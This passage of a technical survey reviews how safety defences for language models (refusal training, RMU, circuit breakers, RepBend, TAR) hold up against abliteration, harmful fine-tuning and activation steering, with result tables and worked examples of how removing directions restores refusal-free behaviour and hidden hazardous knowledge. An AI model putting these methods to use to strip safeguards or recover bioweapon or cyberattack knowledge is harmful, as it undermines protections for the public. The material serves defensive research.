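E₁ is the edited model's prediction error on harmful answers, and E₂ is the unedited model's error on acceptable ones. Lowering the loss therefore makes the edited model worse at producing harmful answers, whereas ReFAT rewards refusals. The logarithm weakens this effect as E₁ grows, because the gradient of −log(E₁) is the gradient of −E₁ divided by E₁.

On the small Gemma model, ART reduced the success of abliteration from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM reduced success from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR reduced success from 76% to 55%. Used alone, ART also raised refusals of harmless requests from zero to 11%.

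A second experiment on Llama-3.1 8B compared abliteration with harmful fine-tuning. It included Vaccine, a defence that trains a model to tolerate small disturbances to its activations.

| | Success of harmful fine-tuning | Success of abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| Representation noising | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
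| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM with ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR with ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART made abliteration less effective but had no effect on fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave some protection against both, but abliteration still succeeded two thirds of the time. Developers can apparently combine protections, but they have to train for each one separately.

TAR's 83% here is hard to reconcile with the earlier 26%. The two experiments used different judges and questions, and the undefended model's figure also rose, from 85% to 99%. But TAR's advantage over no defence shrank from 59 points to 16, so the first table may overstate how well TAR works.

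SEAM and representation noising also did far worse against fine-tuning in Kuo and colleagues' tests than in their developers' tests. The developers used Llama-2 7B and mostly took attack data from the same collection as the defensive training data. Kuo and colleagues used a newer model and trained SEAM on another dataset. Protection against fine-tuning may therefore not extend reliably even to other fine-tuning attacks.

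### Fine-tuning the defences against abliteration

Brugere and colleagues ran the reverse test on Llama-3.2-1B by fine-tuning the defended models on harmful data for 100 steps. They compared the resulting harm, scored from 0 to 1, with the harm from the most effective abliteration attack.

| | Harmful fine-tuning | Worst abliteration attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.727 | 0.832 |
| INSEP | 0.717 | 0.146 |
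| ART | 0.762 | 0.049 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.705 | 0.286 |
| AMRA | 0.716 | 0.527 |
| ReFAT | 0.769 | 0.637 |
| Booster | 0.759 | 0.701 |
| LAT | 0.790 | 0.004 |

INSEP reduced harm by more than 80% under abliteration but by only about 1% under fine-tuning. No defence changed the result of fine-tuning by more than 0.07, and four of the seven made it slightly worse. Even Booster, which was designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, did not help. LAT's score of 0.004 under abliteration is misleading because the model also refused every harmless request.

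The result covers one small model, and a milder fine-tuning attack might have shown clearer differences between the defences. But it makes sense that protection against abliteration would not help here, because fine-tuning directly raises the probability of harmful answers and can change any weight that contributes to a refusal, whether or not the refusal direction is hidden.

### Refusal can return while the edit remains

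Further training can also work against an attacker. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), Glass, Tucker and colleagues abliterated five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then gave them ordinary fine-tuning that was not meant to restore refusals. Abliteration cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset raised it to 61%, although only about 0.1% of the examples contained refusals.

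In a separate experiment, Glass and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores. The refusal rate reached only 7%. The two experiments used different datasets, so this isn't a fair comparison of training methods. Glass and colleagues think the refusal rates differed because of how strongly the training pushed against the edit, since the supervised data included complete examples of refusals. They did not test this by varying the number of refusals.

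The obvious explanation for the recovery would be that training had reversed the weight edit. To test it, let E be the change that abliteration made to the weights and U the later change from fine-tuning. The share of the edit that fine-tuning reversed is:

reversed share = −(U · E) ÷ (E · E)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, so a full reversal, U = −E, gives 1. The share never exceeded 0.79% in any run, including those with models steered towards shorter answers.

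Fine-tuning can change the weights along the refusal direction without undoing the edit. Suppose a matrix originally wrote along that direction with weights (100, 0) on two input features, and abliteration set both to zero. Fine-tuning then changes them to (0.1, 1). The matrix can write along the direction again, but mostly in response to the second feature, and fine-tuning has reversed only 0.1% of the edit. Glass and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. Fine-tuning changed the weights more along the edited direction than along random directions, but the changes were very small and nearly at right angles to the original pattern. The returning refusals therefore probably depend on other parts of the network.

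This also matters for defences, because developers build decoys and aliases into a model by editing its weights. An edit could remain almost intact after a customer fine-tunes the model but no longer work as intended. The developer would need to retest the model's behaviour, since inspecting the weights would not reveal the problem.

Glass and colleagues suspect that the recovered refusal no longer depends on the original direction. If so, removing that direction again would not disable refusal, and ordinary fine-tuning would have accidentally produced something like the protection that ReFAT trains for. They did not steer the models a second time to test this, and an attacker could also estimate a new direction from the fine-tuned model.

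## Scrambling the representations of hazardous knowledge

A model that knows nothing about bioweapons can't help anyone build one, even if an attacker switches off all its refusals. Unlearning tries to bring an existing model closer to that state by changing its weights so it can no longer use the hazardous knowledge. Two influential methods from 2024 did this by scrambling activations. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targeted dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security, and circuit breakers extended the idea to harmful answers in general. Both withstood many prompt-based attacks, but attackers who could change activations undid much of the scrambling, often by removing a direction the defence itself had created.

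### A test of hazardous knowledge

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with a test to measure it, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Experts wrote its 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives an accuracy of about 25%.

Publishing questions about the most dangerous details would be risky, so the experts mostly asked about neighbouring facts and earlier steps. To check that these questions were a fair substitute, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. WMDP measures only knowledge, so a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning to put the facts together,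 though one with a low score probably can't help much.

Researchers usually run the test on Zephyr 7B, an open model from 2023, and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) still uses both. Much of the evidence therefore comes from a model far weaker than those available in 2026.

### RMU and its random target

RMU fine-tunes a model on hazardous text, such as research papers on dangerous pathogens, and on harmless text from Wikipedia. Before training, it picks a random unit vector u, which then stays fixed. Let h be the original model's activation at one chosen layer, and h′ the activation of the model being trained. The loss is:

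loss = (average of ‖h′ − cu‖² on hazardous text) + α × (average of ‖h′ − h‖² on harmless text)

The double bars mean the length of a vector, c sets the length of the target, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term, the forget loss, pulls all hazardous activations towards the same meaningless point. The second, the retain loss, keeps harmless activations where they were. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. In Zephyr the chosen layer lies about a quarter of the way through the network, and the layers after it keep their original weights. On hazardous subjects these later layers now receive meaningless activations, so the model writes nonsense.

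An early version of the method, called CUT, had a more meaningful target. It compared activations for the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a hazardous subject, and pushed the model towards the novice activations. CUT lowered Zephyr's biology score to 29.3%, about the same as RMU, so the target apparently doesn't need to be meaningful.

Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, compared RMU with three other unlearning methods and with their own variant, Adaptive RMU. The table gives Zephyr's accuracy.

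| | MMLU | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1% | 63.7% | 43.5% |
| RMU | 56.8% | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| Adaptive RMU | 55.0% | 23.7% | 26.5% |
| SCRUB | 51.2% | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| LLMU | 44.7% | 59.5% | 39.5% |
| SSD | 40.7% | 50.2% | 35.0% |

RMU brought both hazardous-knowledge scores close to guessing and lowered the MMLU score by 1.3 points. The three other methods removed less hazardous knowledge and lowered the MMLU score by 7 to 17 points.

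Unlearning can greatly reduce accuracy in some subjects without a similar drop in the MMLU average. Li and colleagues found that, with CUT, Zephyr kept its accuracy on university biology and computer science but lost much of it on virology and computer security, including introductory material. They left chemistry out of the unlearning experiments because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. They also suggest that developers could give vetted researchers access to the original model.

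### Adapting the target to the layer

RMU depends heavily on which layer a developer chooses. With c set to 6.5, Dang and colleagues found that it worked at layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr but not at layers 11 to 31. At the early layers, activations on hazardous text were shorter than the target, and training lengthened them towards it. At the later layers, they were already longer, training did not change their length, and the forget loss did not converge.

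Adaptive RMU replaces the fixed length c with a multiple of the original activation's length:

target = β × ‖h‖ × u

With β = 5, an activation of length 2 gets a target of length 10, and one of length 20 gets a target of length 100. On average over layers 11 to 31, this scaling lowered accuracy by a further 15.6% in biology and 9.6% in cybersecurity compared with RMU.

The gain is smaller at the early layer used in the table, where RMU already works. Adaptive RMU lowered the biology score by another 5 points and MMLU by about 2. Its biology score is slightly below chance, so the test could hardly detect further forgetting. The variant mainly lets developers choose the layer more freely and do less tuning.

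### Why searching by gradient fails

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* tested simple prompt attacks on eight unlearning methods. It found RMU and TAR robust, but one attack on a method called ELM recovered 57.3% accuracy.

A stronger attack adds text to the prompt and revises it step by step, using gradients to estimate which token changes would make the desired answer more likely. Li and colleagues tried this with one biology question and one cybersecurity question on the larger model Yi 34B. The attack got the original model to answer within 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours.

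Dang and colleagues explain this by assuming that unlearning has worked well, so that the activation on hazardous text is:

h′ = cu + ε

Here ε is a small error. The term cu is the same for every hazardous prompt, so changing the tokens can affect later layers only through ε. The output hardly changes, so the gradient is close to zero and gives the attacker no useful guidance.

A flat gradient makes successful prompts hard to find, but they may still exist. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) adapted the search to find prompt openings that stop the model from detecting that a subject is hazardous, so the scrambling never starts. The best opening raised an RMU model's biology accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%, compared with 64.4% for the original Zephyr. They warn that standard gradient searches can make noise-based unlearning methods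 look stronger than they are.

### Circuit breakers

Unlike RMU, which targets a subject, circuit breakers target harmful answers. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that a model needs certain internal states to write a harmful answer, whatever trick led it to start. Disrupting those states should therefore work even against tricks that the defence's developers did not foresee.

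Their method, representation rerouting, drops RMU's random target. It only requires the new activation on harmful text to be at right angles to the original one:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h′)) on harmful text

retain loss = ‖h′ − h‖ on harmless text

The maximum stops the first loss from pushing activations beyond a right angle. Training begins with all the weight on rerouting, then gradually shifts weight to the other loss until the two are weighted equally.

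A well-trained model rarely writes harmful answers, so the researchers had to supply them. They left out the harmful requests so that the model's refusals wouldn't interfere. The harmless data include ordinary conversations and requests that merely sound dangerous. For Llama-3, the harmless data also include refusals, so that the model still declines harmful requests in the normal way.

The table shows attack success for some of the ten test conditions, one of which has no attack. The last row gives the MT-Bench score for conversation.

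| | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3 8B, original | Llama-3 8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Gradient search | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefill attack | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Steering | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Altered input embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
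| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

The loss of ability was very small for such a large reduction. A Mistral model trained specifically against gradient search still answered 31.7% of harmful requests on average, and its MT-Bench score was only 6.00.

The following month, Schwinn (2024) raised the attack success rate to 100% in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* by making a few simple changes to the attack on input embeddings. This attack requires control over the vectors that represent the prompt, and Schwinn cautions that the result may not carry over to more realistic attacks.

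Later steering attacks, such as Muhamed and colleagues' repeated estimation of new directions, also reached rates well above the 8.7% in the table. Circuit breakers leave the ordinary refusal mechanism in place, so some of these tests may have measured both how easily that mechanism breaks and how well the scrambling holds up.

### RepBend

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, also disrupt the activations behind harmful answers. Their method, RepBend, turns the vector arithmetic that steering applies to a running model into a loss for fine-tuning, so the change stays in the weights.

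The RepBend paper reports that the method reduced attack success by up to 95% on a range of jailbreak tests, with a negligible loss of general ability, and that it outperformed both RMU and circuit breakers. In Muhamed and colleagues' steering tests, RepBend held up well when the attacker removed a single estimated direction, but repeated estimation broke it more than half the time.

### Clearing the noise

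Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU Is Mostly Shallow*, studied the activations of the RMU version of Zephyr. On hazardous prompts, these suddenly became much longer at the layer RMU targets, as if the model had added one large random vector, which they called "junk". They estimated its direction by comparing the average activations of the original and RMU models on the same hazardous prompts. Removing that direction made the model coherent again and recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity.

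Łucki and colleagues allowed a different direction at each layer and recovered all the lost biology accuracy. They ran the same tests on two other defences. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is an unlearning method that makes hazardous answers less likely, and DPO is a common form of safety training, used here to make the model prefer refusals. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, except in the last two rows, which give accuracy on MMLU.

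| | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the defence | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Directions removed | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Optimised opening text | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Fine-tuned on ten examples without the hazardous content | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| MMLU after the defence | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |
| MMLU, directions removed | 57.3% | 45.6% | 46.7% |

RMU, which Li and colleagues had presented as a way to remove knowledge, was easier to undo than ordinary safety training. NPO held up best, but it had already lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 points, and removing directions lowered it by another 6.5. Its resistance therefore comes with considerable damage to the model's general abilities, some of which the attacker also has to accept.

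These attacks remove directions chosen to undo the unlearning. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tested whether removing the refusal direction would also undo it, using a Llama-3 8B model that had gone through RMU with the invariance penalty developed by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. Removing the direction cut refusals from 98% to zero but did not restore the model's knowledge of hazardous biology, which is how unlearning is supposed to work.

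The result changed when the study removed a direction that targeted the unlearning. Biology accuracy rose from 34.3% to 57.9% with the invariance penalty and from 28.0% to 53.9% without it, compared with 73.2% for the original Llama. The penalty therefore gave no clear protection against this attack. It did help against fine-tuning on school mathematics, after which accuracy reached 57.8% with the penalty and 69.5% without it. This test favoured the penalty, because its developers had designed it around school mathematics.

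### Why the knowledge survives

Training can remove most of the forget loss while leaving the hazardous information in place. Suppose a hazardous activation is (1, 2, 0), where the first two coordinates carry information that later layers need, and RMU's target is (0, 0, 50). The squared distance to the target is 1² + 2² + 50² = 2,505. If training adds 50 to the third coordinate, the activation becomes (1, 2, 50) and the squared distance falls to 5. This removes 99.8% of the loss and leaves the first two coordinates unchanged. Erasing those coordinates would remove only the remaining 5, and it might disturb harmless text that uses them, which the retain loss penalises.

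The model still breaks down, because a transformer rescales each activation before a layer reads it. Rescaled to a length of 1, the original activation is about (0.45, 0.89, 0), while the scrambled one is about (0.02, 0.04, 1.00), so the information is now tiny compared with the noise. If an attacker removes the third coordinate, the activation returns to (1, 2, 0), and the later layers can use it as before because RMU never changed their weights.

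The surviving part (1, 2, 0) is the error ε in Dang and colleagues' formula. It can be too small to guide a gradient search and still contain the information the model needs to answer.

The example also suggests why an early test gave false reassurance. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the right answers from the unlearned model's activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than guessing, and the researchers took this as a sign that the method had done more than hide the knowledge. But a model has to work out an answer before a classifier can read it, and the later layers could not do so while the noise was there, even though the information they needed was still present.

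RMU pushes the activations for all hazardous text the same way, which creates a single direction that an attacker can remove to undo the defence. In the example, hazardous activations move 50 units along the third coordinate and harmless ones stay put. The gap between the two groups is therefore much larger than in the original model, and it points along the direction the attacker needs to remove. INSEP tries to do the reverse for refusal by shrinking the gap that an attacker can measure. Łucki and colleagues also describe a version of their attack that does not need the original model.

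Circuit breakers have no shared target, but their loss allows a similar shortcut. If the original activation is (3, 4, 0), adding 100 to the third coordinate gives (3, 4, 100). The cosine similarity between the two is only 0.05, so they are nearly at right angles, as the loss intends, even though the first two coordinates are unchanged. A real model could satisfy the loss in other ways, and how much knowledge survives depends on which solution training finds.

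Some of RMU's effect seems not to depend on a single direction, since removing one left more than a quarter of the lost biology accuracy and more than half of the lost cybersecurity accuracy unrecovered. Arditi and Chughtai suspect that training made neurons that used to help with hazardous subjects write noise instead, so that their original contribution is gone. Their preliminary tests were inconclusive. Łucki and colleagues recovered all of the lost biology accuracy, which suggests that losing these neurons' contribution, if it happened, did not matter much for multiple-choice questions.

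One of RMU's developers, replying to Arditi and Chughtai, pointed out that the original work was mainly about hosted models, whose users can't change activations. The developer also wondered whether RMU should still count as unlearning. Arditi and Chughtai distinguish refusal, which works like a classifier placed in front of an ability, from unlearning, which is meant to remove the ability. By that standard, much of what RMU does is closer to refusal, although the model produces gibberish instead of declining to answer.

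Other edits can also suppress a model's output without removing the underlying knowledge. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing a single feature stopped Gemma 3 from writing French but not from understanding it.

### Directions from the weight change

The attacks on RMU described so far use hazardous prompts to find their directions. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, found directions without such prompts by comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. They reasoned that the main effects of fine-tuning lie in a few directions of the weight change, which should therefore correspond to the new behaviour.

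The method is mainly meant for monitoring, and flags a prompt or answer if its activations lie unusually far along one of these directions. On a Llama-3 8B with circuit breakers, it flagged 95% of responses involving content that the defence was meant to block, and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. This is useful for detecting misuse, but it also shows that the defence left an easily detectable change in the model.

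The same directions can be removed to weaken the defence. Zhong and Raghunathan obtained these results on the RMU version of Zephyr:

| | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| After RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| After RMU, mild steering | 39.7% | 31.4% | 56.5% |
| After RMU, stronger steering | 56.2% | 34.3% | 57.0% |

The stronger version recovered 77% of the lost biology accuracy and 39% of the lost cybersecurity accuracy, and it hardly affected general knowledge. Arditi and Chughtai achieved similar recovery with hazardous prompts.

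Zhong and Raghunathan combined steering with a prefill attack against circuit breakers and reached an attack success rate of 82.08%. They compare this with 9.6% for an attack on the input embeddings. A fairer baseline is the prefill attack without steering, which they report never succeeded. Steering was therefore essential to the combined attack, but they give no result for steering alone, so we can't tell from this result how well it works without the prefill.

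The method works better on some edits than on others. A model trained to forget the Harry Potter books resisted it best. At the other extreme, *Red teaming LLM unlearning* found that the weight change made by LUNAR, another unlearning method, consisted almost entirely of one direction. Removing that direction restored every answer in the set the model was supposed to have forgotten.

An attacker needs the original weights to compute the change made by fine-tuning, so a developer can block this version of the attack by not publishing them. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried using the fine-tuned weights alone. In detection tests, this worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others.

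### Recovering knowledge or learning it again

Fine-tuning can also reverse unlearning, but the result is harder to interpret. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on a small amount of loosely related text, such as public medical articles, could bring back harmful knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues) objects that some tests put substantial new information into the model. A model that answers correctly afterwards may have learned the facts again, in which case its answers would be weak evidence about whether unlearning had removed them.

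This objection carries less weight against the most striking results. Ten examples that omit the hazardous material can hardly teach a model most of what it needs to answer 1,273 questions on dangerous biology. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems, which contain no biology, brought the RMU version of Llama-3 within 4 points of the original model. Removing a direction involves no further training, so the facts it makes available must already be in the weights.

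WMDP scores may overstate how useful the recovered knowledge would be. They usually come from the probabilities a model gives to the four options, and a model can favour the right letter without being able to explain the answer. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* examined a small sample of written answers to questions where the attack had changed the model's choice. The reasoning supported the correct answer in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for RMU with the invariance penalty.

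The unlearned models were part of the problem, since their reasoning held up only 60% to 63% of the time even on questions they had answered correctly all along. Łucki and colleagues also found that the openings that recovered the most knowledge did not always restore a model's ability to hold a conversation. The accuracy figures are therefore good evidence that knowledge remains in the weights, but they probably overstate how much practical help an attacker would get.

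Unlearning can also weaken the refusals it is meant to back up. In the same study, the original Llama-3 refused 98% of harmful requests, but after unlearning with IDK-AP it complied with most of them even without an attack. IDK-AP resisted the removal of directions fairly well, with the model regaining only 19% of its lost biology accuracy, but it also left the model with an MMLU score of about 47%. A developer who measured only hazardous knowledge would miss both problems.

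### Keeping the knowledge out of the weights

Changing a model's activations can't recover facts the model never stored. Researchers therefore treat a model retrained without the hazardous data as the ideal that unlearning should match. Developers can aim for this ideal directly by filtering the data before pretraining. A filtered model has no scrambled representations for an attacker to restore, and no earlier version that contains the missing knowledge.

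Filtering also has drawbacks. Only the developer can do it, and a developer whose model is already trained must pay to train a new one. Li and colleagues point out that attackers may restore the missing information through fine-tuning. The filter must also separate dangerous biology from useful biology, and RMU's damage to knowledge of introductory virology shows how easily a defence can remove too much.

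Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, might help remove hazardous knowledge from existing models. A developer could first unlearn the hazardous subjects and then train a new model on the result. On those subjects, the new model would see only outputs that were gibberish or showed no knowledge, and it would not receive the weights in which the knowledge had survived. In the example with the activation (1, 2, 50), the new model could learn to write gibberish without learning to compute the 1 and the 2. This works only if the new model doesn't start as a copy of the old one, because a copy would contain the hidden knowledge.

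Neither Łucki and colleagues nor Zhong and Raghunathan attacked filtered or distilled models, so their results don't show how well either approach resists steering. Both should resist it more, because steering can only use what the weights contain. But a capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology and chemistry it still knows.

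## What steering recovers after facts are unlearned

Researchers can test unlearning more directly with harmless facts than with multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. If a developer has trained a model to forget who Harry Potter's best friend is, a researcher can steer the model and check whether it answers "Ron" again.

In *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024) ran this test on a fictional world, invented authors and single facts. Steering recovered much of the information about the fictional world and almost nothing else. The researchers attributed this to the breadth of the topic, but later work suggests that the unlearning method and the choice of steering direction matter at least as much.

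### Three ways to make a model forget

For the fictional world, *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025) used WhoIsHarryPotter, a public version of Llama-2 7B chat. Its developers fine-tuned it to continue Harry Potter prompts with generic text. The paper points out that this weakens the link between a prompt and a fact without directly targeting the stored fact.

The invented authors come from TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark with 200 authors and 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Because the authors don't exist, a model can only learn about them from fine-tuning. Developers fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget a few. Seyitoğlu and colleagues used the small model Phi-1.5 with the benchmark's unlearning code and asked it 40 questions about two of the authors.

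For single facts, they used ROME (rank-one model editing), which slightly changes a model's weights so that the model gives a false answer instead of the true one. They edited GPT-2 XL one fact at a time and asked it 20 questions, for example about a person's nationality or mother tongue.

### Steering towards the forgotten topic

Attacks on refusal remove a direction or push against it. Here the attacker wants to add one that points towards the forgotten topic. To find it, the researchers compared each question with anonymised versions that replace the telling names and places with ordinary ones. "Who is Harry Potter's best male friend?" might become "Who is Peter Smith's best male friend?" The steering vector is:

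s = h(question) − (mean of h over its anonymised versions)

All the versions call for the same kind of answer and use the same grammar, so the subtraction cancels most of what they share and leaves what is specific to Harry Potter. The researchers added a multiple of s only while the model was generating the first token of its answer. The method doesn't require the original model or the correct answer.

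An attacker who doesn't know the answer still has to recognise it among the model's outputs. Seyitoğlu and colleagues sampled 2,000 short answers to each question and assumed the attacker would trust the most common word. If "Ron" appears in 10% of the answers and no wrong name appears in more than 3%, the attacker picks "Ron". They used AUC to measure how well word frequency ranks correct answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance.

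On 62 Harry Potter questions, the AUC was 0.98 for the original Llama-2, 0.75 for the unlearned model and 0.92 for the unlearned model with steering. Steering closed about three quarters of the gap between the unlearned and original models. It made correct answers more common for many questions and slightly less common for a few. The original model answered all of these questions easily, so the result is weak evidence about obscure details.

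The 0.75 means the model was leaking answers before anyone steered it. *Leak@k* (2025) criticises most tests of unlearning for checking only the model's single most likely answer, which can miss such leaks. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that the same public model also revealed the rules of Quidditch and the word "Quaffle" in response to an indirect question, although it credited the sport to Terry Pratchett's Discworld novels.

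For almost every TOFU question, steering either made correct answers rarer or didn't change how often they appeared. On ROME, it made the false answer less likely and spread the probability more evenly over the alternatives, but the true answer did not become the most likely one again. In two examples, the true answer was among the 40 most likely tokens. The researchers attribute this to names such as Tapio Kantanen, which hint at a nationality even if the model doesn't recognise the person.

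### Does breadth explain the difference?

Seyitoğlu and colleagues suggest that a broad topic leaves many associations for steering to restore. A model can link Harry Potter to his best friend through their school, their adventures or their conversations, which its training data covers in books, scripts and articles. Unlearning cuts these links, and steering towards the topic restores enough of them to recover the answer. A TOFU author's birthplace may appear in only one training sentence, so the model has no other associations that lead to it.

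This is plausible, but the three tests also used different models and unlearning methods. The models also learned the TOFU facts in fine-tuning and the others in pretraining. Any of these differences could have produced the same pattern.

Shah and colleagues tested the role of associations more directly, using facts about Harry Potter and US senators. They mapped which people, places and events appear together in the source texts, then scored each prompt by how closely the names in it connect to the central figures. Before unlearning, models recalled facts more often for better-connected prompts, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. The correlations fell to 0.16 to 0.33 after the Harry Potter method and became negative, at −0.14 to −0.25, after gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely. Shah and colleagues think that well-connected facts share weights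 with many others, so gradient ascent damages those weights repeatedly.

They also rewrote prompts to raise the score without changing the question. With the rewritten prompts, recall rose from 0.11 to 0.69 in the model unlearned with the Harry Potter method, but fell from 0.13 to 0.04 in the one unlearned with gradient ascent. The rise may only reflect hints from the extra characters named in the prompts, but hints alone would not explain the fall. Associations therefore seem to help recovery after the Harry Potter method but not after gradient ascent.

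Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) report results in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* that are harder to reconcile with the breadth account. They also had models forget two TOFU authors, by training Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma-2 9B to answer questions about them with a form of "I don't know". They then recovered much of the lost knowledge with one steering direction per layer. To find these directions, they made a copy of the model from before unlearning forget different authors, and measured how its activations changed. Subtracting that change from the activations of the model under test recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge on Qwen and 90% on Gemma. Random vectors recovered much less. Directions computed from English questions also worked, to varying degrees, in four other languages.

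These figures are an upper bound on the risk. The attacker needs the model from before unlearning, and anyone who has that model can ask it for the facts directly. The researchers also tuned the steering strength on the forgotten questions. The result is still strong evidence that the facts remained in the weights, because the steering direction came from other authors and could not have supplied the answers.

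The two TOFU experiments probably differ because anonymised steering pushes the model towards an author, while Xiang and colleagues' direction cancels a learned tendency to suppress answers. If a model has learned to suppress information about an author, pushing it towards that author might even strengthen the tendency.

### Weight-derived steering on the same Harry Potter model

WhoIsHarryPotter is also the model that best resisted the weight-derived steering of Zhong and Raghunathan. In one example, they asked what creature Aragog is, and the unsteered model described a mysterious healing creature from a "Harry Huggins" story. With steering, it described a giant, intelligent, spider-like creature from the Harry Potter books, but named R.L. Stine as the author and placed the creature on a planet called Hexaria. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that this kind of fine-tuning changes a model's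 beliefs more deeply than RMU does.

This result and the 2024 one conflict less than they seem to. Zhong and Raghunathan give one worked example and no success rate. Seyitoğlu and colleagues counted an answer as a leak if it contained the right keyword, so "spider-like" might well have counted. They also looked for the most common word in thousands of short samples, while Zhong and Raghunathan read a single longer answer, which has more room for errors.

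The attack that removes a weight-derived direction takes away something that fine-tuning added. If fine-tuning also weakened the link between the Harry Potter books and J.K. Rowling, that attack would not repair the link, but the attack that adds a Harry Potter direction might compensate for the weakness.

### Suppressing, replacing and removing

Unlearning can have three different effects, as a small example shows. Suppose a model gives the answer with the highest score. Before unlearning, the true answer scores 5, "I don't know" scores 2 and a false answer scores 1.

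- **Suppression** subtracts 6 from the true answer, which leaves it at −1, and the model says "I don't know". The 5 is still there underneath, so an attacker who cancels the subtraction gets the true answer back.
- **Replacement** lowers the true answer to 1 and raises the false one to 5. An attacker who cancels the boost to the false answer brings it back to 1, level with the true one, but has nothing that favours the truth. The ROME result looks like this.
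- **Removal** lowers the true answer to 1 and leaves the rest alone. The model says "I don't know", as it does after suppression, but steering has no stored fact to bring back.

Unlearning can also leave a fact intact and raise the score of a false answer above it. For example, if the true answer's score stays at 5 while the false answer's rises to 9, steering that cancels the increase makes the model give the true answer again. Nobody can tell from the model's ordinary answers whether a fact was erased or only outscored.

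*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests whether an image classifier has suppressed or deleted a forgotten class by steering the class's features back in. It treats a rise in accuracy on that class as a sign of suppression. Recovery shows that something survived, but failure to recover doesn't prove deletion, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong vector, as the two TOFU experiments illustrate.

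### Knowledge traces in the weights

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, avoid this problem by inspecting the weights. Their benchmark, ConceptVectors, uses the fact that an MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

The vectors v are parameters of the model, and the numbers m depend on the input. Multiplying a vector by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, which shows which tokens the vector promotes. For one vector in Llama-2 7B, the highest-scoring tokens include "Harry", "Hog" and "wand".

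The researchers used GPT-4 and their own judgement to find vectors with a clear theme. They then added noise to each vector and kept those where the noise made the model's answers worse on the vector's own concept but not on others. This left 285 concepts, 105 in Llama-2 7B and 180 in OLMo 7B, including Netflix and the Olympic Games.

They applied common unlearning methods to each concept and checked how much its vector had changed. The table gives some results for Llama-2. The first column compares the vector's top tokens before and after unlearning, and the other two compare the wording of the model's answers. In all three, 1 means no change.

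| | Top tokens of the concept vector | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| MEMIT | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Concept vector erased directly | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

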